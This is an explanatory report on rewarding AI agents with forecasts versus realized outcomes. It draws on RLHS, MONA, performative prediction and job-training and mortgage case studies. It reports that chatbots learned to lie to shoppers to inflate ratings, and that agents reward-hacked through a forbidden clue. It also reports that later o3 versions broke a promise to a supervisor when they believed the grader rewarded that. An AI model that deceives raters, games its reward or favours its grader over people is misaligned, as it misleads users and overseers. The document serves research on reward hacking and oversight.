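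Even a completed trial may not measure the outcome that matters. In Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025), Tibau Martorell says that most confirmatory trials still rely on early signals, many of them unvalidated, instead of survival or quality of life. Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit* covers a study of 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017. The FDA had converted 63% of them into full approvals, although only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, and it granted one full approval after a negative trial. An employment office would have much the same problem if it settled its week-6 forecasts at month 6 by counting interviews again instead of checking who was in work.

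## Whether an agent can influence the forecast that rewards it

Settlement corrects an inflated forecast only after the agent has learned from it, so it matters whether a coaching agent can raise the week-6 forecast without improving anyone's prospects. Two groups of researchers have run experiments on this. One recommends showing raters the consequences of an agent's advice, at least simulated ones, before they judge it, while the other recommends keeping consequences out of the rating.

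### Showing raters the outcome first

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training favours the kinds they rate highly. People usually give these ratings straight after the conversation. A shopper who rates a chatbot before her television arrives is rating how good she expects the television to be, and much of what she knows about it came from the chatbot. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that such ratings reward a chatbot for raising expectations.

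Let s be the facts, such as which televisions have an 8K screen, and let z be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the benefit she can expect if the facts are s and she acts on z.

- The foresight value is the average of U(s, z) over facts drawn from the shopper's own beliefs, b(s | z).
- The hindsight value is the average of U(s, z) over facts drawn from a world model, W(s), a program that predicts outcomes without reading the conversation.

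In both cases, the conversation affects what she buys. In the first, it also affects how good she thinks the purchase is.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K screen and no television in the shop has one. An unsuitable television is worth −1 to her, the cheapest suitable one would be worth 1, and going home with nothing is worth 0. The shop's chatbot tells her that the cheapest television has 8K. She is 90% sure this is true, so she buys it. The foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but the hindsight value, computed by a world model with the right specifications, is −1. Had the chatbot told the truth, she would have gone home, which is worth 0 on either measure. The lie therefore earns a higher reward than the truth when the chatbot is trained on foresight, and a lower one when it is trained on hindsight.

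RLHS, short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, avoids waiting for a real outcome. A real or simulated user acts on the chatbot's advice, a world model simulates what happens next, and a rater sees this before giving a rating. Liang and colleagues accept that the world model will make mistakes. They argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort these mistakes because they don't depend on what it tells the user.

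This is only partly reassuring, because a chatbot can exploit the world model's mistakes even if it can't change them. If the world model overrates a retraining course, a coach trained this way will learn to recommend it.

The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N steps of the outcome, ignoring everything afterwards changes the measured difference between two agents by at most γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount on later benefits, and each step's benefit lies between r_min and r_max. For a job coach with monthly steps, a discount of 0.95, and benefits between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 20. A two-month simulation could miss a difference of up to 17.1, and a 24-month one up to 5.5. The bound does not account for errors within the simulation.

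### The shopping experiments

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, which were hidden from the shoppers. A larger language model played the shoppers and served as the world model. The researchers scored the result separately from the ratings. A shopper got 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet her requirement. If she bought a suitable product, her score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

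Training on immediate ratings gave a small chatbot an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its shoppers' true utility averaged −0.71. After training with simulated hindsight, the average rating was lower, at 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, weaker model served as the world model. In one published example, no product had the 8K screen that the customer wanted. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that two did, while the one trained with hindsight told her that none did.

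Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other trained with hindsight. Each person received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the chatbot twice, before and after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and these choices determined the regret rate.

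| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the ratings people gave before learning this had no significant correlation with true utility, so a company that collected only those ratings could not have told whether the chatbot was helping people.

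The purchases were imaginary, but the differences are large enough to be good evidence that an agent can learn to inflate the expectations of the people who rate it. However, the hindsight raters both judged later and knew a fact about the product that the others could get only from the chatbot, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging later. A rater who had looked up the manufacturer's specifications would have caught the lie about the 8K screen without any simulation. The experiments therefore don't test a well-informed overseer, which is what the other camp recommends.

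### Why MONA's researchers disagree

*MONA* replies to Liang and colleagues by name. It treats flattering or misleading a rater as a single-step hack that better oversight should address, and it objects to using hindsight because that brings back multi-step hacks.

A variant of the loan experiment based approval on the decision a fixed model reached when it finished the task, and multi-step hacking returned even though the agent's training was still short-sighted. Short-sighted training doesn't stop an agent from setting up a hack for another party to finish if that party's result counts towards the agent's reward.

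The designers had forbidden using nationality, but it still made decisions match the outcomes better, so the agent earned reward for it under accurate hindsight. Inflated expectations played no part in this, and a better simulator would not have helped.

*MONA* ranks six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself and approves actions that would help her do it.
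2. She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. She relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a team of researchers.
4. She finishes the task herself in a simulator and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

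The researchers expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. RLHS is closest to the fourth, because someone other than the agent acts in the simulation.

The first MONA paper allowed rewards based on prediction markets despite the risk that traders would bet on a trick's success. About three months later, the researchers ruled out using any highly accurate simulator, such as a prediction market, to predict the future for a person to rate. A good enough forecast rewards a trick just as the real result would.

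MONA's argument implies that a more accurate week-6 forecast can be a more dangerous reward, even though a statistician would consider it a better forecast.

### Beliefs about the future and the future itself

In the shop experiment, the chatbot could not change a television's resolution, so the only way to cheat was to change what the customer believed. In the loan experiment, the agent's work shaped the decision that earned the reward. Each experiment also put the losing method at a disadvantage. The raters who gave immediate feedback in the shop had no independent facts, and a forbidden clue was a perfect predictor in the loan data.

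A job coach could cheat in both ways. In the invented figures below, the rater forecasts whether the client will actually have a job at month 24, and the simulator predicts what the office's survey will record.

| What the coach does | Real chance of a job | Rater's forecast | Simulated survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives sound advice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exaggerates the client's progress to the rater | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
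| Teaches the client to report odd jobs as employment | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Foresight feedback rewards exaggeration most, and simulated hindsight rewards the misleading survey answers. If the rater could check the coach's claims against the client's file, her forecast in the second row would fall to 0.40. If the office checked employment against tax records instead of asking clients, the simulated result in the third row would also fall to 0.40. With both checks, either method would favour sound advice.

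Liang and colleagues are therefore right about advice on facts that the agent can't change, when raters would otherwise have to take the agent's word for them. MONA's researchers are right when the agent can shape whatever produces the measured result, or when the result rewards something people would object to. Coaching mostly fits MONA's case, but the coach also makes many factual claims, such as what a vacancy pays, and for those the office could use hindsight or look up the answer.

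The protection in RLHS depends on leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt, which is also harder for a coach than for a shop assistant. In the shop, the prompt needs to include only which product the customer chose. A simulation of a client's next two years has to account for the quality of her application letters, which the coach helped to write. Once the letters are in the prompt, the coach can learn to write letters that improve the forecast rather than letters that appeal to employers. The office could include only bare facts, such as which jobs the client applied for, but the simulation would then ignore much of the coach's help.

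Unlike real records, a simulator can in principle show whether the simulated client has a job, not just what she tells a survey, so the coach would gain nothing from misleading answers. But an office would probably build its simulator from old survey results, so the simulator would learn to predict survey answers rather than employment.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

An agent can change a forecast, and the forecast can change the result. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that the idea is more than a new name for Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being useful when people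 make it a target. The bank's forecast can make itself come true even if nobody is trying to game it.

An employment office's forecasts could easily influence the outcomes they predict. Suppose its human advisers see the week-6 forecasts and spend more time on the clients who look promising. A biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues fits this situation. Half the clients have strong records and half have weak ones. The forecaster gives the first group a chance of 0.5 + θ and the second 0.5 − θ. The real chances are 0.5 + μ + εθ and 0.5 − μ − εθ, where μ measures how much the record matters by itself and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the result.

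With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, a forecaster that ignores its own influence gives strong clients a 0.60 chance of finding work, but 63% of them find it. The forecast matches the outcome it produces only when θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143. The forecast is then 0.643, and 64.3% of strong clients find work. Perdomo and colleagues call this forecast performatively stable because retraining on the new records would leave it unchanged.

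The forecaster's expected squared error is smallest when θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25, which means forecasting 0.75, although only 67.5% of strong clients then find work. This exaggerated forecast has an expected error of 0.225, against 0.230 for the stable forecast. Exaggerating lowers the error because it pushes the real chances further from one half, which makes the results easier to predict.

A penalty for squared error encourages honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the result. Changing the penalty doesn't remove this problem in general. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if an honest forecast is normally the only best one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that for every such rule, there are cases where the best-scoring forecast differs from what the forecaster will believe after making it. This can happen even when exactly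 one honest forecast exists.

The stable forecast has a different drawback, which is that it can reduce clients' chances of finding work and still be accurate. Clients with weak records would have had a 0.40 chance of finding work if the forecasts had no influence. The stable forecast gives them 0.357, advisers neglect them, and 35.7% find work. The forecasts therefore match the outcomes for both groups. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that shape outcomes while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true results. Retraining may not help either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where methods that look for a stable predictor converge on the one with the largest expected error on the outcomes it causes.

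Neither side's remedy deals well with forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. If the coach's glowing note raises a client's forecast, advisers may give her extra time, and she may find work because of it. The forecast would then prove correct at settlement, and a rater with hindsight would approve, even though another client lost the time she gained. A simulator that isn't given the note would miss this effect, and an overseer might approve the note without realising where the extra time came from. It would be simpler to hide the forecasts from everyone who works with the clients and use them only to calculate the agent's reward.

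### Models that side with their grader

An agent can learn to flatter without any concept of a rater, but a model that can work out what its grader rewards might find such tricks sooner and might look for them in tasks it has never seen. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their work.

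The researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They did this because telling a model directly what the grader prefers doesn't work well, since the model may interpret this as a test. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and that users, for example, prefer the opposite, while the other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the first style much more often than the second copy does, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

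They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead, behaviour changed comparatively little from version to version.

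In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
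|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. In a separate check on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model, but only from 2 to 15 for another.

All the o3 results come from a single training run, and mostly from short coding tasks. The rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. The invented documents may also have had side effects. Both sets made the early version break fewer promises, probably because they repeatedly mentioned honesty. These problems make the exact figures uncertain, but they do not easily explain the widening gap between the two beliefs. The researchers also found that the change was not due to later versions absorbing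 the documents better or reasoning for longer.

A model can side with a grader without deceiving it, and Højmark and colleagues did not test whether the models would try to change a grader's forecast. Still, the result should worry proponents of both MONA and RLHS. A MONA agent has an incentive to win the overseer's approval, and a model that already favours its grader might do so by misleading her. Under RLHS, the same model might try to work out what the simulator gets wrong. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes is the main cause, because trying to satisfy the grader works under almost any reward. They did not study a model trained only on an overseer's forecasts, so their results do not show whether MONA would slow the trend.

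### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A fair test needs a task in which the agent can cheat in both ways, by making a false claim that impresses the rater or by taking several steps that make the later measurement look good. The task should finish within minutes, so that researchers can score every agent on a real outcome that played no part in its reward. They could then train copies of one model with MONA's short-sighted method and vary only the source of approval:

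1. A rater who knows only what the agent says and doesn't see the outcome.
2. A rater who can check the facts independently but doesn't see the outcome.
3. A rater who sees an outcome from a simulator that never reads the agent's words.
4. A rater who sees an outcome from a simulator that does read them.

The comparison between the second and third groups matters most. If informed raters resist the false claims while simulated outcomes bring back the multi-step trick, MONA's argument is right. If the agent still talks informed raters into forecasts that are too high, and the third group does better on the real outcome, the case for RLHS is much stronger. The first group would show how much of the benefit in the shopping experiments came from knowing the facts. The fourth would show whether RLHS still works when the simulator has to read what the agent wrote.

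Heath's small study of MONA replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one and left approval based on simulated outcomes to future work. That work could start from his software for the camera task with little effort, but the task has no rater for an agent to persuade, so it could test only half of the dispute.

The researchers would also need to train for a long time and test repeatedly during training. Changing o3's beliefs about its grader shifted the rate of broken promises by 16 percentage points in the early version and 78 in the late version, so a test that stopped early could make either method look safer than it is.

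## Whether forecasts stay accurate once rewards depend on them

A forecast can match past outcomes well and still mislead an office that rewards its agents for high forecasts. Picking the option with the highest forecast introduces some error even if nobody cheats. Agents add more error if they learn to raise the forecast without improving the outcome, which is called metric gaming. A simple statistical correction can address the error from picking but not the error from gaming.

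### Picking the highest forecast

Suppose an office compares 100 versions of its coaching agent. Let V be a version's true value and E the error in its forecast, so that the forecast is F = V + E. V and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. F therefore has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of the 100 forecasts averages about 3.55.

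V and E contribute equally to the spread of the forecasts, so on average half of a high forecast is luck. The winner's true value therefore averages only about 1.77, even though the forecasts were right on average across all 100 versions.

The office can correct this by multiplying each forecast by Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(E)), which is 1/2 here. This correction, called shrinkage, can change which version wins only when some forecasts are noisier than others. For example, a forecast of 3 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 0.75, while a forecast of 2 with an error variance of 1/3 shrinks to 1.5.

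Shrinkage doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, though. Suppose an hour of real coaching raises V by 0.2, while an hour of booking pointless interviews raises E by 1. If the office halves every forecast, the coaching adds 0.1 to the forecast and the interviews add 0.5, which is still five times as much.

Comparing more versions can even make the result worse. In the invented figures below, each version has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a trick that gives it a forecast of 10 although its true value is −1.

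| Versions compared | Average winning forecast | Winner's average true value | True value if no tricks existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.92 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 7.64 | 0.02 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | −1.00 | 2.29 |

Training is also a search for whatever scores highest. Many developers train agents against a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Researchers call it reward-model over-optimization when the predicted rating keeps rising while real quality levels off or falls. The shopping experiments showed a similar gap. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored highly but left its simulated shoppers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Developers can limit the damage by stopping early, just as the office in the table does better with 10 versions than with 100. But the forecast rises all the way down the table, so developers need real outcomes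 to tell when to stop.

### How job-training centres timed their results

The US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 gave more than 620 local centres wide freedom over whom to train and how. The Department of Labor judged the centres by results and gave modest budget increases to those that beat their standards. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes how the department kept revising its measures as it learned how centres were exploiting them.

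The key measure in the early years was the share of people in work on the day a centre closed their case. The department knew this didn't show what the training had achieved, but measuring that properly was slow and expensive. A randomized trial at just 16 centres took seven years and cost over $21 million by one estimate.

Centres could choose when to close a case. Under an earlier programme, some cases had stayed open for two or three years after the person's last contact, because an unemployed person counted as a failure only once the case closed. The department therefore told centres to close any case after 90 days without training.

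On the last day of training, the centres typically closed the cases of people who already had jobs. They kept each of the other cases open until the person found work or the 90 days ran out. If they had reported everyone on the last day of training, their employment rates would have been 20 percent lower on average.

Centres could also choose the year in which a failure counted. Suppose a centre has a standard of 64%. It has closed 100 cases, 70 of them with the person in work, and has 20 unemployed people waiting. Reporting nine of them would bring its rate to 70 out of 109 (64.2%), but a tenth person would lower it to 63.6%, so it reports nine and leaves 11 for next year. A centre with no chance of meeting its standard would report all 20, because it would miss the standard anyway. Courty and Marschke found that, at the end of the year, centres doing either very well or very badly closed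 unemployed people's cases sooner.

Courty and Marschke (2002), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that this gaming hurt the programme's true goal and was not just harmless bookkeeping. The centres that gamed most had the smallest earnings gains per person. Gaming was not randomly assigned, and badly run centres might both game more and train people worse, which could also explain the pattern. Still, Barnow and Smith, in a review of research on the programme, note that several different comparisons suggest gaming did harm, and they call the size of that harm surprising.

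Some centres manipulated the start date too. According to Barnow and Smith, these centres helped people look for work without enrolling them, then enrolled those who found a job and closed their cases almost immediately. At 12 centres, researchers interviewed people who had qualified for the programme but never formally enrolled, and 53% had received some service. In 1992, the department required centres to count everyone who received a substantive service.

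By then it had also moved the measurement date. From 1990, it measured employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. Courty and Marschke surveyed administrators, and nine of the 11 who answered this part said staff had begun following people through those months. One centre phoned clients in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing, or pressed employers to keep a client until the third month. All said they offered no placement help or counselling after the third month.

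The survey is small and relied on memory, but the change looks like a partial improvement, since childcare can help someone keep a job and closing a file on a convenient day doesn't. Courty and Marschke suggest going further and measuring on a random date within a fixed window. The employment office could check whether each client is employed at a random point between months 18 and 30, so the coach couldn't aim for a particular week.

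Courty and Marschke conclude that the only way to find out whether a measure is safe to reward is to try it, because past data can't show this. Before anyone pays for high employment rates, the training centres with the highest rates may be the ones that train people best. Once payment starts, the easiest way to get a high rate may be to choose when to report results, and the centres with the highest rates may then be the ones that neglect training.

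Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, propose checking whether the relationship between a measure and the true goal changes once the measure comes into use. In the earlier example, each extra point of forecast goes with half a point of true value on average. If gaming adds an independent amount to each agent's forecast, with variance 4 across agents, an extra point goes with only a sixth of a point, because Var(V)/Var(F) falls to 1/(1 + 1 + 4). But if every agent gamed by the same amount, the ratio would stay at one half and the test would miss the gaming.

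### Loans that matched the score

US mortgage lenders were in effect earning money on a forecast when they sold their loans. A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, while one that sells it to investors receives a price based on what the investors can see, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The share of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) that lenders sold this way rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

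Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that selling loans to investors changed what a credit score meant. A careful loan officer might learn that a borrower is about to lose her job or that an appraiser has inflated the house's value. Investors can't verify these facts, so they won't pay for them, and a lender that plans to sell the loan has little reason to look for them. Borrowers with a given score then become riskier on average, even though nobody has tampered with the score. The version published in 2015 adds that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported facts even when unreported ones suggested a worse borrower.

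To test this, they fitted a statistical model to loans made from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than predicted, and the errors grew for loans made after that. The table shows how far the predictions fell short for the last two years with the original model, after refitting it on all loans from earlier years, and after also giving it the later change in house prices.

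| Year of loan | Original model (points too low) | Refitted model | Refitted, with house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Falling house prices explain much of the failure in these two years, but not the errors for loans made from 2001 to 2004, when prices were still rising. The errors were also largest where a loan officer's knowledge would have mattered most, such as for borrowers with low credit scores. As a check, Rajan and colleagues predicted defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, when lenders still kept most subprime loans, and the average error was close to zero.

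In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in the interest rates lenders charged, but by 2006 they explained almost 50%. Lenders seem to have stopped using much of their other information.

This is strong evidence that the old relationship broke down, but weaker evidence that loan sales were the main cause. Sales rose steadily over a decade in which much else changed, and default models have also failed in a period with almost no such private sales. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would be hard to detect in a coach. An agent rewarded on interviews and sessions could report both accurately and still stop doing anything the forecast leaves out, such as checking whether a client can get to the workplace by bus.

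### Accurate forecasts that make poor rewards

A signal that predicts outcomes well can steer training towards the worst option, even if the agent doesn't game it. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that choose which message to send to each customer. A sale may come weeks after the message, so the programs learn from a quicker signal instead.

In one simulation, customers with a stronger signal were more likely to buy (a correlation of 0.77), but the messages with the strongest average signal had the lowest average sales. A program that maximized the signal therefore chose the worst message and produced 50% fewer sales than one that chose at random. Likewise, the version of the coach that books the most interviews could get the fewest people into work, even if clients with more interviews find work more often under every version.

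Lee and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the average signal and the average outcome for each option, instead of looking only at individual customers. They tested this on public data about forest types, using a classifier's confidence as the signal. Giving extra weight to rare types, a routine step, made the choices 27% less accurate than always guessing the most common type, even though the signal still correlated positively with success in individual cases. The recommended comparison clearly showed a problem only when the extra weight was larger, so it can also miss problems.

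On a real marketplace, Lee and colleagues found that a same-day signal favoured the messages that led to the fewest sales within 30 days. They compared only five messages, so this suggests the signal can mislead but doesn't prove it. A later live test used a reward chosen with their method, and overall business results didn't improve. They think the messages were too alike for the choice between them to matter much. They didn't randomly assign the old and new rewards, which would have been the decisive test.

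Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of that kind in *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*. GuanDan is a Chinese card game for two teams of two, and a match lasts about 12 rounds on average. The researchers trained a forecaster on complete matches to estimate each team's chance of winning from facts that all players can see. Given one position from an eventual winner and one from an eventual loser, the forecaster gave the winner a higher chance about 75% of the time.

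They then trained pairs of agents from the same starting point. One agent in each pair learned from the levels its team gained or lost in each round plus the final result of the match. The other received the same reward plus

β · [Φ(after the round) − Φ(before the round)],

where Φ is the forecasted chance of winning and β is about 2, which made the forecast roughly a tenth of the size of the whole reward.

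The forecast helped in three of the first five pairs and raised the average win rate against the starting agent by 1.7 percentage points. The researchers then registered a plan for five more pairs. The forecast helped in none of these, and the average win rate was 2.8 points lower. Across all ten pairs, the average was 1.5 points lower, a difference that chance could explain. Yet the best-known agent from the first batch beat its partner in 57.2% of 2,000 matches, so a team that had trained only that pair would have reported a clear success.

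Gaming probably doesn't explain this result. The forecaster was about as accurate in the pairs where it seemed to help as in those where it seemed to hurt. In a smaller test, shuffled forecasts did about as well as real ones, although the uncertainty was large. The experiment also doesn't show that forecasts can't replace waiting for the real result, because both agents received it at the end of every match.

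In Yao and colleagues' coding experiment, by contrast, the judge's forecasts were poor but worked at least as well as real tests, probably because they distinguished between attempts more often. The frequency of a signal also mattered in a simulation by Lee and colleagues, which compared two rewards that favoured the same choices. One was available every time and the other only 10% of the time, and the program with the frequent reward was 50 percentage points ahead early in learning. A forecast's accuracy on old records is therefore a poor guide to its value in training. To measure that value, developers have to train several agents with the forecast and several without it, then compare their real outcomes.

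### Whether waiting reduces gaming

The training centres gamed realized outcomes by choosing the day employment was measured. The people they reported as employed did have jobs on that day. Paying for realized outcomes therefore doesn't prevent gaming if the provider controls when or how those outcomes are measured.

Waiting for the outcome still makes some tricks harder, since keeping a client in work for three months takes more effort than filing a form at the right time. It also gives the provider a reason to care about things that no forecast includes. Rajan and colleagues argue that a lender that keeps its loans will pay to find out that a borrower's job is insecure, because the lender bears the loss.

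A longer wait isn't always worthwhile, however. Barnow and Smith describe a study of a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. Employment and earnings three months after the programme indicated its effect better than the same measures on the closing date, but measuring them at six months added little.

British social impact bonds differ in how much room they leave for gaming. At Peterborough, the measurement period was the year after a prisoner's release, so the provider couldn't choose dates that would improve its results. Projects in the Life Chances Fund had more room because they picked their own main outcomes and targets. Larger payments were linked to more success in these projects, which could reflect more help for clients, but also more careful timing and paperwork. The evaluators' interviews favour the first explanation, although providers would be unlikely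 to volunteer the second.

### How often to refit the forecaster

The Department of Labor set each centre's standard partly with a statistical model that adjusted for conditions such as local unemployment and the kinds of people the centre served. The department refitted the model every year on a single year of data. Barnow and Smith advise against this because it made the standards volatile without any corresponding benefit.

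Estimates based on several years of data are steadier but slower to reflect gaming. Suppose 60% of clients with three interviews used to find lasting work, but only 30% do once the careless coach starts booking pointless interviews. A forecaster fitted to three old years and one new year of equal size would estimate 52.5%, which is 22.5 points too high. One fitted to the new year alone would be right on average, but its estimates would be less steady because it would use only a quarter of the clients.

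The office could instead check the forecasts often and refit them only when they fail. By a standard calculation, about 20 clients with known outcomes are enough to detect a fall from 60% to 30%, and about 190 to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. Lee and colleagues also recommend repeated checks on whether the signal still points towards the better options, but they don't say how often.

The delay is a bigger obstacle than the number of clients. The refitted mortgage model's predictions for 2006 used loans made as late as 2005, whose full two-year outcomes would not be known until 2007. A lender at the start of 2006 would have had complete outcomes only for loans made by the end of 2003. So the error of 15.1 points probably understates how badly a model refitted in real time would have done.

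The employment office has the same two-year delay, and an agent that changes every week can learn a new way to game the forecasts long before the office can detect the last one from its records. Refitting may also just shift the gaming, as when the training centres moved their attention from the closing date to week 13. The office could get an earlier warning by checking whether a random sample of clients are in work at month 6. This check wouldn't affect the agent's reward, so the agent would have no incentive to game it. If the extra interviews had led to no extra jobs by then, the office would learn 18 months before the final outcomes arrived that the forecasts were failing.

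## Cream-skimming, or being rewarded for choosing easy cases

A coaching firm that can choose whom to coach can improve its figures without gaming the forecast or the records. Suppose the employment office has 100 easy clients and 100 hard ones, and the firm has room for 100. An easy client has an 80% chance of being employed at month 24 without coaching and an 82% chance with it. For a hard client, the chances are 20% and 35%.

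| Whom the firm coaches | Coached clients in work | Extra jobs due to coaching | Jobs among all 200 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy clients | 82 | 2 | 102 |
| 50 of each | 58.5 | 8.5 | 108.5 |
| 100 hard clients | 35 | 15 | 115 |

If the office pays one unit for each coached client in work, the firm earns 82 from the easy clients and 35 from the hard ones. The firm has the same reason to prefer easy clients if the office instead pays on a forecast in week 6, because an accurate forecast would also be 82 and 35.

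If the office pays for the difference from the baseline, the firm earns 2 from the easy clients and 15 from the hard ones, which reverses the incentive. The office's money is better spent on hard clients unless coaching one costs more than 7.5 times as much as coaching an easy client.

A firm's success rate can also rise while it produces fewer extra jobs. Switching from an even mix of clients to only easy ones would raise the rate from 58.5% to 82% but reduce the extra jobs from 8.5 to 2.

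All this assumes that hard clients gain more from coaching. If easy clients gained more, the firm would be choosing the people who benefit most, but only because they are easy cases.

### Who got into US job training

The Job Training Partnership Act told centres to serve "those who can benefit from, and are most in need of" training. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, point out that these may be different people. A centre could raise its measured results by enrolling people with good prospects, whether or not training helped them.

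There is some evidence that centres did this. Heckman and colleagues cite a Tennessee study which predicted that 61.6% of participants would have been placed in work, instead of 70.7%, if they had been drawn at random from those eligible. The centres' choices may not explain the whole gap, since many of the least educated eligible people had never heard of the programme. Staff had the most influence after they had accepted an applicant. At that stage, black applicants, people who had not finished high school, people from poorer families and those without recent work were less likely to enrol.

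Caseworkers in Corpus Christi, Texas, instead favoured applicants with low predicted earnings, against their centre's financial interest. Centres could not spend their rewards on staff bonuses, which may have left caseworkers freer to follow their sympathies. An AI agent would have less of this protection against cream-skimming, because a training reward acts directly on the model that makes the choices.

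Heckman and colleagues used the programme's randomized trial at 16 centres to estimate the harm from selection. They assumed that training did not change how women ranked by earnings, and compared women at the same rank with and without access to the programme. In the bottom fifth, training made no difference to women's earnings over the next 18 months. It added a fairly constant $800 from there to the 90th percentile, and more at the very top. The pattern for men was similar but less certain.

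On these figures, choosing women with better prospects wasted little, while serving only the bottom fifth would have wasted a lot. Other comparisons gave mixed results. Women on welfare gained more over 30 months than other women did, but among men, those who had a job when they applied gained most over 18 months. Heckman and colleagues conclude that cream-skimming had little effect on the programme's efficiency and that objections to it must rest on fairness.

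The estimates are too imprecise to rule out large differences between groups, but they give us good reason not to assume that the hardest cases gain most.

In the same trial, the centres' measures tracked the programme's achievements poorly. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, sorted participants into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and training centre. They then checked whether groups that did well on a short-run measure, such as employment on leaving the programme, had also gained most in work or earnings over 18 or 30 months. No measure explained more than 12.5% of the variation in gains. For women, groups with better scores tended to have gained less in 15 of the 16 comparisons, although most of these relationships were not statistically significant.

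Measuring 13 weeks after people left, instead of on the day they left, usually made the prediction worse. The study of home health aides found the later date better, but everyone in that programme trained for the same occupation. In a broader programme, some people go on to further courses, which lowers their employment at first and raises their earnings later.

Noise explains some of the poor result, because rough estimates of each group's gain would make even a good measure look weak. The centres' measures also recorded only how participants were doing, whereas a surrogate index compares the early signals of people with and without help. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against rewarding early outcomes alone than against rewarding a forecast of the difference help makes. Barnow and Smith similarly conclude that performance systems in US job training as a whole encouraged cream-skimming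 and did not raise the programmes' average effect.

### Picking and parking in British contracts

A provider can also accept hard clients and then neglect them, a practice called parking. Carter and Whitworth examined cream-skimming and parking in the UK's Work Programme, a national scheme for unemployed people. In *Performance Management in Social Impact Bonds*, Dixon (2020) cites their work when warning that providers can game payment for outcomes in these ways.

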